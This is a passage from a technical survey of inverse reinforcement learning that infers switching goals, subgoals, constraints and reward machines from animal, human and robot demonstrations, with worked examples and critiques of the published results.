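Several recent studies infer switching rewards from a dataset of mice exploring a dark labyrinth for seven hours. The labyrinth has 127 locations, one of which supplies water. The method of Zhu and colleagues, hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL), has a hidden Markov chain over a fixed number of intentions, each with its own reward. It avoids repeated IRL searches by reading the differences between Q-values directly from the animal's choices. With β = 1, the softmax rule implies

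Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = log P(a | s) − log P(b | s)

If a mouse turns left at a junction 80% of the time and right 20% of the time, the Q-values of the two turns differ by log 4, or about 1.39. When the transition function is known, solving a set of linear equations then gives the rewards.

For mice deprived of water, the researchers used 200 trajectories and set the number of intentions at two using the Bayesian information criterion, which balances fit against the number of parameters. They called the intention that led to the water "thirsty" and the one that led to the entrance "tired". The thirsty intention dominated at first, and the tired one dominated later. For mice with free access to water, they again chose two intentions, which they called "exploring" and "tired".

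HIQL predicted held-out behaviour better than dynamic IRL, an earlier method in which the reward drifts smoothly instead of switching. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a step function describes changes in a mouse's intentions better than a smooth one. But in a simulated test, HIQL also did better when both methods had only one intention, so part of its advantage comes from how it solves for the reward. The stronger evidence for a step function is that adding intentions improved HIQL's predictions for the thirsty mice considerably, but dynamic IRL's only slightly.

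In another experiment, nine mice chose between two water spouts, and the rewarded side changed once a mouse was usually right. The criterion allowed two or three intentions, and the researchers chose three because that made more biological sense. The mice were right 86% of the time under "exploitation", 64% under "disengaged" and 56% under "exploration", in which they switched sides whether or not they had just received water. Zhu and colleagues regard choosing the number of intentions by hand as an advantage, since it lets a scientist decide how finely to divide the behaviour. The number is therefore partly the scientist's decision.

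In a Markov chain, the probability of switching rewards doesn't depend on how long a mouse has been searching or how much it has drunk. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) describes SWIRL, a 2025 method by Jingyang Ke and colleagues that lets switches depend on location and rewards depend on recent history. SWIRL includes this history in the state, so storing two locations instead of one increases the number of states from 127 to 127², or 16,129.

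Sheng and colleagues' own model, PRISM, replaces the Markov chain with a small recurrent neural network. The network processes the trajectory step by step, keeps a summary of earlier steps, and outputs a probability for each intention. The number of intentions is again fixed in advance. With three intentions, PRISM identified seeking water, going home and exploring. Its average log-likelihood on held-out labyrinth data was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. If these are averages per step, PRISM gave the mouse's actual move a probability about 8% higher.

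This comparison may be unfair to SWIRL. In the labyrinth, PRISM's network takes the mouse's current action as an input. Unless the test score leaves that action out, the network can choose an intention to fit the same move it is supposed to predict.

Sheng and colleagues also applied PRISM to recordings of people operating robot arms by remote control. The log-likelihood rose from −1.81 with two intentions to −0.82 with six, without levelling off. They still chose four, which they labelled approach or depart, grasp, carry and idle, because with five or more the segments became too short to interpret. Predictive fit therefore could not determine how many intentions the operators had. A nonparametric prior would have given a number, but one that depended on the choice of prior.

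HIQL's rewards can take any value for each state and action, so they can reproduce any policy. Good predictions are therefore evidence that the behaviour divides into a few policies, but not that the animal values what the researchers' labels suggest. With both HIQL and PRISM, researchers found that mice at times head for the entrance, and they labelled this "tired" in one paper and "home" in the other.

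All these methods need a finite set of states. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) describes behaviour using recurring patterns, or motifs, whose weights change over time. It can fit the movements of freely moving mice, but converting the motif weights into rewards requires a value function that is tractable only for discrete states. The researchers therefore checked their inferred rewards only in discrete experiments.

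### When a solver returns zero

Switching goals can cause a more basic failure. Ng and Russell's original formulation of IRL includes an optimization problem that requires the demonstrator's action to be optimal in every state. Among the rewards that satisfy this condition, it favours small ones that make the chosen actions clearly better than the alternatives. The problem is convex, so any local optimum is also global.

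*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) points out that the solver is likely to return zero reward everywhere when the demonstrator pursues conflicting subgoals. Suppose someone walks to the right-hand end of a corridor and back. If both directions must be optimal in every cell between the ends, and standing still is also possible, all the cells must have the same value and so the same reward. No action is then better than any other, and the penalty on large rewards makes zero the best solution. A large enough penalty also produces zero reward everywhere, even when the demonstrator is consistent.

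They address this by dividing the recording into segments and solving a separate problem for each. Within a segment, the actions need to be optimal only in the states visited there, and only compared with moves to other visited states. A move that would leave this set counts as staying in place. This makes each problem small, but it also rules out shortcuts through unvisited states, so a detour within a segment can look optimal.

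Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker tested the method on a simulated snake that chased one reward at a time around a 48 by 48 grid. Each time the snake reached the reward, another appeared at random. The recording had 2,022 actions, and the reward moved 48 times. The method does not infer the segments between these moves, so the researchers gave the solver the times of the moves. The solver located every reward exactly, in about 9 milliseconds per segment, and the resulting policies matched 94% of the snake's actions.

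The speed is impressive, but the reward locations were easy to find. Each segment ended when the snake reached the reward, so taking the last cell of each segment would also have found them.

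## Adding constraints and task structure to subgoals

A reward at the end of a movement doesn't specify how to make the movement. Suppose a robot carries a full cup to a shelf in 20 moves, and with each move it can also tilt the cup 10° one way or the other. The only reward is for having the cup upright on the shelf. The robot could tip the cup to 100° on the way, straighten it by the last move, and collect the same reward at the same time as if it had kept the cup level. At each of the first 19 moves, a tilt in either direction is as good as no tilt. If we ignore worse actions, the softmax rule gives a demonstration in which the cup never tilts a probability of (1/3)¹⁹, or about 1 in 1.2 billion.

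With two more upright poses spaced along the demonstrated route as subgoals, there are at most seven moves between subgoals, so the robot can't tilt the cup by more than 30° without losing time. But those two poses would be in the wrong place on the way to a different shelf, while a rule to keep the cup within 30° of upright would apply on any route.

Such a rule may hold for only part of a task. In an experiment from *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a person moves a cup to a container, pours, and puts the cup down on the other side. The cup has to stay roughly upright before and after pouring, but not during it.

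### Inferring a goal and a constraint together

*Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2019) extends BNIRL so that each group of actions has both a subgoal and a local constraint. The constraint limits which states the demonstrator may enter while pursuing that subgoal. The method, CBN-IRL, learns the subgoals and constraints from a single demonstration.

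A constraint on one feature has the form

|fₖ(s) − f̄ₖ| ≤ ζ

where fₖ(s) is a feature of the state, such as the tilt of the cup or its distance from a wall. The average of that feature over the group's recorded states is f̄ₖ, and ζ is a tolerance that the researchers tuned to reproduce the demonstration. This makes the constraint a band around the average, which isn't always what the demonstrator had in mind. If someone stays about 20 cm from a wall and ζ is 5 cm, then keeping 40 cm away breaks the constraint, even if the person only wanted to avoid hitting the wall.

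CBN-IRL enforces a constraint c by changing the transition function:

T_c(s, a, s′) = 0 if s′ breaks c, and otherwise T(s, a, s′) / Σ T(s, a, s″), summing over the states s″ that satisfy c

The likelihood is BNIRL's softmax rule with Q-values calculated from T_c. In the cup example, a tilt that breaks the constraint has no successor state under T_c, so its Q-value is 0. With the numbers from the earlier corridor example, moving with the cup level has a Q-value of 90.4 ten steps from the goal. At β = 1 this move is practically certain under the constraint, but has a probability of one third without it. Each of the first 19 moves therefore multiplies the odds of the constraint over no constraint by about three.

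When moves are unreliable, the division in the formula can make a reckless move look perfectly safe. Suppose a fast move keeps the cup level with probability 0.1 and spills it with probability 0.9. Removing the forbidden spill and rescaling the rest gives the level outcome a probability of 1. The problem doesn't arise if moves always succeed.

For a robot arm, a regular grid over all positions and angles would be too large. The method therefore works on a graph of sampled states:

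1. Sample states around a rough guide path and connect them into a graph, then find the path through the graph that best matches the demonstration.
2. Calculate Q-values for each candidate subgoal, with and without constraints, for a list of possible feature averages.
3. For each group, draw a subgoal and a constraint together, choosing the subgoal from the group's own recorded states.
4. Reassign each action to a group by multiplying the CRP probability by the new likelihood.

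The sampler repeats steps 3 and 4, and the robot uses the most probable result. Drawing the subgoal and constraint together helps because one may make sense only with the other. The far end of a curved pipe, for example, is a poor explanation for a move around the first bend unless the demonstrator also has to stay inside the pipe. The rule for step 3 is

P(gⱼ, cⱼ | everything else) ∝ P(gⱼ, cⱼ) × ∏ᵢ P(aᵢ | sᵢ, gⱼ, cⱼ), multiplying over the actions in group j

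Park and colleagues mistakenly print a sum here, as does the original BNIRL paper, and Willibald and Lee repeat the mistake in their 2025 extension.

Five features allow 32 combinations of constraints. To limit the search, Park and colleagues first discard features that are never steady over any stretch of the recording. They then let each group have either all the remaining constraints or none. The sampler therefore infers where the constraints apply, but the first step mostly determines which ones they are. A demonstrator who keeps a cup upright and also happens to hold it at a steady height would appear to care about both.

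### Pipes that bend

Park and colleagues first tested CBN-IRL on a flat map, where the demonstrator followed a semicircular path at a fixed distance from a wall. BNIRL and CBN-IRL both found two subgoals, but only CBN-IRL reproduced the curve. BNIRL came closer to the demonstration when a higher η gave it more subgoals. The researchers then generated 1,000 randomly shaped winding passages and trained each method on one demonstrated passage. Whether BNIRL used 2 or 16 subgoals, its paths differed more from the ideal ones than CBN-IRL's did.

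The main test was to pass a clamp along a pipe without touching it. Each method learned from one demonstration on a straight pipe, then was tested from 100 random starting poses on each of four pipes. A trajectory optimizer turned the learned goals, rewards or constraints into smooth motions. The table gives the number of successes. Where an entry has two numbers, the first is for η = 0.001 and the second for η = 10.

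| Method | Straight | 90° bend | 180° bend | Several bends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed reward | 100 | 100 | 16 | 0 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 99 | 100 | 39 | 0 |
| BNIRL | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| CBN-IRL | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 98 | 95 / 98 |

BNIRL had 3 subgoals at the lower η and 17 at the higher one. The extra subgoals made no difference, as expected, since 17 points along a straight pipe contain no information about how to go round a bend. CBN-IRL went from 2 subgoals to 8 with almost no change in its success rate. The success rate therefore does not show how many subgoals the demonstrator had.

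The result depends heavily on the choice of features, which included the clamp's distance from the pipe's centre line, its angle to the pipe and its progress along it. A bent pipe is much the same as a straight one when described by these features, so "stay near the centre line and aligned with the pipe" works for both. Someone who already understood the task chose them. The test also doesn't separate the effect of the learned constraints from that of ordinary obstacle avoidance. One of CBN-IRL's features was whether the clamp was touching the pipe, and Park and colleagues don't explain whether BNIRL's planner had a collision check too. If it didn't, some of BNIRL's failures are weak evidence about subgoals.

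They also used CBN-IRL on a real UR5 robot arm. It learned two subgoals for each task, and when to apply the constraints, from simulated demonstrations on a simpler pegboard and a straight pipe. The arm then inserted a screwdriver into a pegboard and passed a clamp along a pipe with several bends. They gave no count of successes and failures for the arm.

### Regions instead of points

CBN-IRL can constrain positions and angles because they determine which states the robot can enter. Willibald and Lee point out that it can't constrain contact forces, which don't appear in its transition function. It also needs more planning for each additional feature. If each of three features could independently take ten average values, CBN-IRL would have to plan for 1,000 constraints with every subgoal.

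Their method leaves the transition function alone and treats the features as extra data. It uses a CRP to group the recorded samples into skills. Each skill k has subgoals and a constraint region, which is a Gaussian distribution over features such as forces, distances and angles. The likelihood of sample i in demonstration d is

P(sample i | skill k) = P(sᵢ, aᵢ | gₖᵈ) × N(fᵢ; μₖ, Σₖ)

The first factor is the subgoal score described earlier, which compares the recorded route to the subgoal with the best route. The second is the Gaussian density of the features fᵢ, with mean μₖ and covariance matrix Σₖ. The number of planning problems no longer depends on the number of features. The covariance matrix can also represent relations between features, but only roughly linear ones, such as a spring's force rising in proportion to its compression.

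A skill has a separate subgoal gₖᵈ in each demonstration, because the gripper's pose is never exactly the same twice. These subgoals come from a Gaussian subgoal region that the demonstrations share. The subgoal and constraint regions both have a Normal-Inverse-Wishart prior, a standard prior for a Gaussian with unknown mean and covariance. With this prior, the mean and covariance can be integrated out exactly, which leaves a Student-t distribution for a new subgoal, centred near the subgoals from the other demonstrations.

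For example, suppose the subgoals in two demonstrations are 10 and 12 cm from a box, and the one-dimensional prior has a mean of 11 cm, the weight of one observation, 3 degrees of freedom and a scale of 3 cm². In a third demonstration, a candidate at 13 cm has about a quarter of the prior density of one at 11 cm, and a candidate at 15 cm has about 1/39. The prior density is higher for candidates close to the earlier subgoals, but the recorded actions can still outweigh it.

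Sharing skills in this way assumes that every demonstration contains every skill, and the algorithm deletes any skill that lacks samples from even one demonstration. If a person skipped an optional step once, the algorithm would delete the skill for that step. A beta process avoids this by letting each demonstration use its own subset of skills.

The two factors in the likelihood can also have very different weights. The subgoal score is between 0 and 1, so at β = 5 a single sample can favour one skill's subgoal over another's by at most e⁵, or about 148 to 1. A single force reading at the mean of one skill and four standard deviations from the mean of another with the same spread favours the first skill by about 3,000 to 1. With a dozen features, the measurements may largely determine the grouping.

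The box-pushing results are consistent with this, since clustering on features alone came fairly close to the full method. But the subgoals made a visible difference when the robot turned back after pushing the box off the table. The force and distance didn't change suddenly there, and only the full method separated the two movements.

### Using the reasons for an action to notice a failure

A sudden drop in the force on a robot's gripper is normal when the robot is putting an object down but a sign of failure when it is carrying one. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing what the robot is currently trying to do, and Willibald and Lee use the inferred skills for this.

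For each skill, a separate model learns what velocity and force the demonstrator used at each pose. The robot imitates these rather than planning its motion from the subgoal reward, and it moves on to the next skill when it enters the current skill's subgoal region. IRL is used to divide the recording into skills and to provide these stopping conditions.

The same model predicts how much the velocity and force should vary at each pose. If the readings are further from the prediction than any in the training data, relative to the expected variation, and this lasts for 300 milliseconds, the robot stops. It then handles the failure as follows:

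1. If the failure looks unfamiliar, the robot asks a person to confirm this and to demonstrate a recovery.
2. The segmentation method divides the recovery into skills and attaches them to the skill that failed.
3. When a similar failure occurs during that skill, a classifier recognizes it from the latest readings and the robot performs the recovery.
4. The robot resumes with whichever skill's training data best cover its current pose.

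In the first robot experiment, a person demonstrated once how to pick up an object and align it on top of another. The method divided the demonstration into six skills. When the robot later lost the object while carrying it, the robot detected the change in force, stopped and learned a recovery. The recovery is tied to the carrying skill rather than a particular moment, so the robot can use it wherever it drops the object along the route.

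In the second, much harder experiment, the robot had to pick up a plastic crate with a motorless, spring-loaded gripper by pressing, sliding and rotating it in the right order. From three demonstrations, the method found the five phases that the researchers had described. It assigned 74.9% of the samples to the correct phase, compared with 61.5% for a method that detects sudden changes in force and 55.6% for one that fits straight lines to the path. Willibald and Lee don't report clustering on features alone for this task, so how much the subgoals contributed is unknown.

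Three demonstrations were not quite enough for the robot to do the task. It pressed too weakly to compress one set of springs, so a person had to push along with it during a supervised run. The failure detector learned from six successful runs, including three by the robot.

The researchers then caused four kinds of failure in the third phase: pushing against the gripper, locking its slides too early, pulling it away from the crate, and giving the robot the wrong crate position. The detector caught all of them and raised no false alarms in successful runs. ConditionNET, a neural network trained on labelled videos of successes and failures, also caught every failure but correctly classified only a third of the successful runs. It did better than the detector on individual video frames when the gripper missed the crate, because the gap is visible on camera before the forces become abnormal.

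The same detector did much worse when the task wasn't divided into skills. It missed two of the four kinds of failure entirely and raised an alarm in every successful run. This is good evidence that the detector needs information about the current phase, but not that the phases must come from inferred subgoals, since a hand-made division might have worked as well. The test was also small. The dataset had ten failures of each kind, and the researchers held out about 30% of these. They reported no success rate for the recoveries.

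### Constraints from video

Qiu and colleagues infer constraints by optimization instead of sampling. They track a few points on each object in a video and assume that the person moves those points as little as the constraints allow. If the recorded path bends around an obstacle when a straighter one was available, a constraint must be responsible, and the closest approach to the obstacle indicates the minimum allowed distance. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which hold at the best solution of a constrained problem, express this reasoning mathematically. An optimizer searches for the constraint thresholds and stage boundaries that come closest to satisfying them.

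These constraints can be one-sided, so the arm may keep further from an obstacle than the demonstrator did. In 1,000 simulated trials, an arm carried a cup past an obstacle while keeping it within 30° of upright. A method that learned a reward with no hard constraints reached the goal every time but avoided the obstacle in only 2.1% of trials. The constraint-learning method always avoided it. Two other baselines avoided it about 97% of the time, one by imitating movements and the other by asking a vision-language model (a neural network for images and text) to propose constraints. The constraint-learning method satisfied the learned constraints 100% of the time, compared with about 64% for these two baselines, but it had itself inferred the thresholds used in this comparison.

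On a real robot arm, the method succeeded in all five trials of the pouring task and all five trials of placing a hammer on a shelf. It needs less prior knowledge of the dynamics than CBN-IRL, because it can learn them with a neural network or, for human videos, assume very simple ones. However, the analyst has to provide the possible types of constraint for each stage. In a rope-tying simulation, the method also chose the right sequence of stages from three proposed ones, but the error for the wrong ones was only about 1% higher.

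A recording may not contain enough information to identify a constraint. For example, a handle that moves a few centimetres could belong to a drawer or a wide door. *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) deals with this ambiguity by having the robot make exploratory movements and feel what happens.

### Waypoints and subgoals for neural policies

Many neural methods use subgoals to make a robot's policy easier to learn. *Waypoint-Based Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2023) introduced Automatic Waypoint Extraction (AWE), the straight-line method in Willibald and Lee's comparisons. The user chooses how large an error to allow, as *Single-Shot Learning of Stable Dynamical Systems for Long-Horizon Manipulation Tasks* (2024) explains. A neural policy then learns to predict the next waypoint instead of the next small movement. In *Improving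 Robotic Imitation Learning via Trajectory Standardization* (2026), Yang, Qian and colleagues note that this changes only the policy's target, so pauses and uneven speeds remain in the training data.

The number of waypoints depends on the allowed error. A quarter-circle with a radius of 20 cm needs three straight segments if the error can be up to 1 cm, and eight if it can be up to 1 mm. With the crate, Willibald and Lee needed an error limit of 10 mm for the contact phases, and at that limit AWE split the curved approach into segments that had no meaning for the task.

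A simpler approach is to put a subgoal wherever the gripper opens or closes. *GHOST* (Krishna, Eisner et al., 2026) uses this rule for robot demonstrations, with subgoals in human videos marked by hand. One network predicts the gripper's pose at the next subgoal from camera images, and another moves the robot there. This raised the success rate for folding a baby's onesie to 80%, from 10% with a single network that predicts movements directly. When the subgoal network's only training data for towels was human videos, the robot succeeded in folding a towel 40% of the time. Training that network on robot demonstrations of towel folding instead raised this to 90% with no change to the movement network, so choosing the subgoals was the harder part.

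*Improving Vision-Language-Action Model Fine-Tuning with Structured Stage and Keyframe Supervision* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same gripper events as additional training targets for a large pretrained robot model. The average success rate on ten simulated tasks rose from 52.4% to 59.8%. The gripper rule suits picking and placing, but Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that it may be wrong for pouring, stirring or hammering, where much can happen while the gripper stays closed.

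Other methods divide the task without relying on the gripper alone. *VADF* (2026) gives frames from one expert video to a vision-language model, which names the stages, but the prompt fixes how many there are. *HiMaCon* (2025) learns subgoals at several time scales from unlabelled recordings, so a short movement can belong to a longer one. *StageWAM* (2026) infers stage boundaries and predicts the next stage's target as a learned code rather than an image or a pose.

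The Bayesian methods need far fewer demonstrations than the neural methods. CBN-IRL used one, and Willibald and Lee's method used three. Krishna and colleagues used 17 to 100 for each task and Xu and colleagues used 50, and both groups started with networks pretrained on other data. But the Bayesian methods need a description of the state, a model of how actions change it, and features hand-chosen for the task. The neural methods work from camera images and don't need a dynamics model.

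A Bayesian model has a posterior over the number of subgoals, their locations and the grouping of the actions, but both Park and colleagues and Willibald and Lee keep only the most probable sample, so their robots act on a point estimate. The network of Xu and colleagues also predicts a single target, while that of Krishna and colleagues predicts a distribution over poses. This distribution covers uncertainty about where the gripper might go next in a new scene, but not about how many subgoals a demonstration had, because the gripper rule or a human annotator sets that number before training.

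## Where a sequence of subgoals fails to describe an intention

A subgoal model can reproduce a demonstration closely and still be wrong about what the demonstrator wanted. Sometimes the recording contains too little information to single out one goal, and the analyst can only report the uncertainty. In other cases the intention isn't a list of places, so a sequence of subgoals can't describe it however much data there is.

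### Goals that explain the same steps

Suppose a robot drives east along a corridor of 30 cells. It starts at cell 1, and the recording stops when it reaches cell 11. Under the rescaled likelihood, the ten steps are equally likely whichever cell from 11 to 30 is the goal. With a uniform prior, each of these 20 cells has a posterior probability of about 5%, so naming one as the robot's goal would be arbitrary.

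The best reply is to keep the whole posterior, as Šošić and colleagues do. It still supports the useful prediction that the robot will probably continue east, because 19 of the 20 equally probable goals lie further on. An analyst who allows only visited cells as candidates can't make this prediction, because no candidate lies further east. At β = log 9, the restriction also gives cell 11 a posterior probability of about 87%, a level of confidence that the recording doesn't support.

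A trip from the other end would narrow the posterior, but more recordings of the same ten steps would not. If a robot with the same goal starts at cell 30 and drives west to cell 18, only cells 11 to 18 remain plausible.

Keeping the posterior helps less when a goal takes no extra effort. Suppose a person walks the same ten steps and drops a letter into a postbox at cell 6 without slowing down. The person would have taken the same steps without the letter, so the steps contain no evidence that the postbox mattered. To infer this goal, the analyst would have to record the letter as part of the state.

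### Goals the demonstrator never reached

On open ground, someone walks straight towards a tower, turns aside to look at a pond, and then walks straight towards the tower again. The recording ends before they arrive. If only visited places can be subgoals, the model needs three: the point where the walker turned aside, the pond, and the point where the recording stopped. The first and third depend only on when the walker happened to turn and when the recording happened to end. Šošić and colleagues give a similar example, in which a distraction interrupts a plan.

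Letting any place be a subgoal solves this problem. The two stretches of the walk towards the tower run in different directions, and the tower is the only place straight ahead on both. The interruption makes the goal easier to locate, because with a single straight walk every point along the line would be equally plausible.

This requires more planning. At BNIRL's speed on the 400-cell grid, planning for every cell would take about 82 seconds, which is manageable, but it would be impractical on a grid with a million cells.

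Using the recording to generate candidates beyond the visited states takes less work. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) describes a similar method for people spelling words with lettered blocks. When someone puts "i" on "n", the method proposes "pink" as a possible goal, then uses Bayesian inference to check each proposal against later moves. If the next move puts "t" on "p", "pink" becomes less plausible. For a walker, an analyst could propose the doors and shops that lie ahead. However, the inference can't recover a goal that isn't among the proposals.

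A wider prior also doesn't determine what happened to the goal. If the walker had gone home from the pond, the tower would still explain the first part of the path, but BNIRL and its successors have no variable for whether the walker gave up on the tower or postponed it. An assistant offering to help would need to know which of these had happened.

### Actions that no subgoal favours

By giving every state its own subgoal, ddBNIRL-S can reproduce every optimal policy if moves always succeed, but not if the outcome of an action is uncertain. When moves always succeed, the state that an action leads to can serve as its subgoal, since no other action gets there sooner. Šošić and colleagues make the claim without this condition, calling it intuitive and omitting the proof.

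Suppose a hiker in fog wants shelter and can take one of three paths. Path a ends at hut x or hut y, with probability 1/2 each. Path b ends at hut x with probability 0.6 and otherwise on a bare hillside, z. Path c ends at hut y with probability 0.6 and otherwise on the hillside. The hiker stays wherever the path ends. The table gives the probability that each path leads to a given goal, and the Q-values are proportional to these probabilities.

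| Goal | Path a | Path b | Path c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hut x | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Hut y | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Hillside z | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Either hut | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the huts are equally good and the hillside is worthless, path a is best. But no single place, taken as the only goal, makes it better than both other paths. If the goal were hut x, path b would be best, and if it were hut y, path c would be. If it were the hillside, both b and c would be better than a. If it were the starting point, all three paths would be equally good, because the hiker never returns there.

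The softmax rule can partly hide the problem. At β = log 9, a model that gives equal probability to hut x and hut y assigns 0.38 to path a and 0.31 to each of the other paths, so it predicts the right path for the wrong reason. With a higher β, or if the model always picks the best action for each subgoal, the prediction is wrong.

A feature subgoal can describe the intention in this example. If the analyst has recorded whether each place has a roof, the subgoal "a place with a roof" covers both huts and makes path a the best choice. The probability that twenty hikers all take path a is then nearly 4 million times what it would be if they were all heading for hut x.

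However, feature subgoals don't rescue the general claim, because they treat every state in the set as equally good. Suppose hut x is worth 1, hut y is worth 0.5 because its roof leaks, and the hillside is worth 0. The paths now have different odds:

| Path | Hut x | Hut y | Hillside | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| b | 0.45 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| c | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

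Path a is again best, but no set of places favours it. Path b is more likely than path a to reach hut x, and path c is more likely than path a to reach one of the two huts. Path b or c is also better for every other set, except the set of all three places, for which the paths tie. Explaining a preference for path a requires a reward with more than one level above zero.

These failures are probably uncommon in robot tasks, where most moves have roughly the intended effect. The more practical worry is that subgoals can reproduce too many policies for a good fit alone to be evidence of goals. On a 400-cell grid with eight reliable moves, one subgoal per cell can produce nearly all of the 8⁴⁰⁰ (about 10³⁶¹) possible policies.

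If a few subgoals explain many choices, that is evidence that the demonstrator was pursuing them. When one direction in eight is best for a certain goal, someone moving at random has about a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of choosing it 20 times in a row. But 20 subgoals chosen afterwards, one for each move, would fit any 20 moves. An analyst could check where a model falls between these extremes by shuffling the recorded actions among the states and refitting it. If the real demonstration needs about as many subgoals as the shuffled one, the subgoals explain very little.

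### Order, conditions and repetition

A sequence of subgoals can't express a conditional intention such as "fetch the key only if the door is locked." If the door was locked during the recording, the list is the key, the door and the room behind it. If it was open, the list is just the door and the room. A robot that follows the first list may fetch a key it doesn't need, and one that follows the second may get stuck at a locked door. No method can learn the condition from recordings of only one case, but BNIRL can't represent it even with recordings of both.

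ddBNIRL-S would handle the instruction if the state included whether the door is locked and whether the robot has the key. The subgoal would be the key when the door is locked and the robot doesn't have the key, and the room otherwise. This has the usual drawback of adding memory to the state.

Reward machines offer a more compact memory. A reward machine has a finite set of nodes, including a starting node. Each state of the world has a label, such as "key" or "locked". When the agent enters a state, the current node and the state's label determine the next node and the reward. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) points out that the node records how far the agent has got, so if the node counts as part of the state, the reward doesn't depend on any earlier history.

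Four nodes are enough for the robot in the hall, one for each place it might be heading. When the robot reaches the east room, the machine moves to the node for the north room, and so on until the robot returns to the dock and the cycle restarts. In the locked-door example, the label "locked" moves the machine to a node where only finding the key counts as progress. The machine never enters that node if the door is open.

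In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) infer the nodes and rewards from a demonstrator's behaviour and the labels. If the demonstrator acts differently in the same state after two different histories, those histories must have led to different nodes. In the hall, the robot goes north after visiting the east room and west after visiting the north room. A single reward on position cannot explain this change of direction, but the method uses it as evidence that the machine needs separate nodes for the two cases.

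The algorithm collects every such pair of histories and turns each into a constraint. A solver then looks for a machine that satisfies all the constraints, starting with one node and adding more until it succeeds. In one test, the demonstrator patrolled four rooms in a fixed order on a 3 by 3 grid with a hallway between the rooms. Histories of up to nine labels were enough to recover the true machine, apart from the names of its nodes, which is far fewer than the 144 steps needed for the proof's guarantee.

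The method can't distinguish between machines that produce the same behaviour, and there can be many of them. In a block-stacking task, the demonstrator had to build one arrangement and then another without passing through a forbidden one. After either success or failure, it had nothing left to gain and moved at random, so its later actions didn't show whether it had succeeded. With up to four nodes allowed, more than 1,000 machines fitted the behaviour. A machine with three nodes also fitted it, although the true one had four.

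The labels must also be supplied or inferred. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) presents a method that infers the labels and the nodes together. On a 4 by 4 grid with four rooms to patrol, the method recovered both, but it ran for two hours and had to store 414 million pairs of histories, which took up about 25 gigabytes. A version that queries only histories on which the candidate machines differ needed 0.15 gigabytes for the pairs and ran for about an hour.

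This is a lot of data for 16 cells, given that BNIRL needed only five demonstrations for the loop. Both reward-machine methods also assume the analyst knows the demonstrator's action probabilities after every history up to some length, which one recording can't provide. Shehab and colleagues describe their 2026 work as a foundation rather than a finished practical method.

They also distinguish two reasons why an agent might need memory. The task may require it, as when a robot has to visit rooms in order, or the agent may be unable to see everything. A robot that remembers which door was locked may have only the goal of getting into the room, and use the memory to avoid a wasted trip. Behaviour that depends on history therefore doesn't prove that the agent's goal has several stages.

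Subgoals could also be a first step towards a reward machine. *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) describes a method that takes camera recordings of an expert building a pyramid, clusters features of the images into subgoals, and constructs a reward machine from them. BNIRL's subgoals might be used the same way, but someone would still have to infer how their order depends on what happens.

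Temporal logic expresses similar instructions as formulas with words such as "eventually", "always" and "until". "Don't try the door until you have the key" can be written as a formula, and so can "always eventually return to the dock", which describes a patrol with no last step. Shehab and colleagues note that methods for learning formulas from demonstrations may need many examples labeled as satisfying or violating the instruction. The problem is also ill-posed, because a formula that permits everything fits every good demonstration, just as a constant reward does, and a formula that permits only the recorded path fits too. Researchers therefore restrict the search, for example to formulas built from a template. Like the choice of features in BNIRL, the template partly determines what kind of intention the method can find.

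### Tasks that no reward on states can express

Problems with order also arise outside subgoal models. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied which tasks a designer can convey with a reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. They proved that some tasks have no suitable reward, for each of three ways of specifying a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories.

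A simple example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. The agent may go north, east, south or west forever, but it may not turn. A reward that makes all four policies optimal has to make every direction optimal in the cells they share, so it cannot penalize an agent that goes north in one cell and east in the next.

BNIRL can find four subgoals in recordings of four people who each walk in a different direction. But the CRP ignores order, so a fifth person who zigzags is as probable as one who walks straight, provided the two pursue each subgoal equally often. ddBNIRL-T would assign the straight walk a higher probability, but it would treat each turn as a new goal rather than a broken rule.

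Such tasks also occur outside specially constructed examples. Abel and colleagues tested randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small random environments, and under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of these sets had no suitable reward. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a reward for a task or shows that none exists.

One good reply is that the result depends on how the state is described. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) stresses that the result applies to rewards that are Markov in the same state space as the environment. If the state also recorded the agent's first direction and whether it had since turned, a reward for not having turned would express the task. The other reply is that one of the counterexamples, as the same paper notes, compares two policies that differ only in a state neither reaches, which hardly matters in practice.

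The other reply is to use a reward with several components. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that every set of deterministic policies has a reward of this kind that characterizes it. However, the paper gives no algorithm for checking whether a task needs one component or several, and inferring several from behaviour is harder than inferring one.

### Means and ends

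Suppose someone wants a gem behind a locked door and fetches a key on the way. If the state is only the person's position, the detour to the key doesn't look like progress towards the gem, so BNIRL needs a separate subgoal at the key. If the state also includes the key and the lock, a single subgoal at the gem explains the whole trip, because fetching the key is part of the best route. Whether the model treats the key as a goal therefore depends on how the analyst defined the state.

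The difference matters only when something changes. If the owner removes the lock, a robot that follows the inferred subgoals still fetches the key, which wastes 20 steps if the key is ten steps out of the way. A robot whose only goal was the gem would walk straight in. If the key is removed too, the first robot can't complete its subgoals, even though it could walk through the door.

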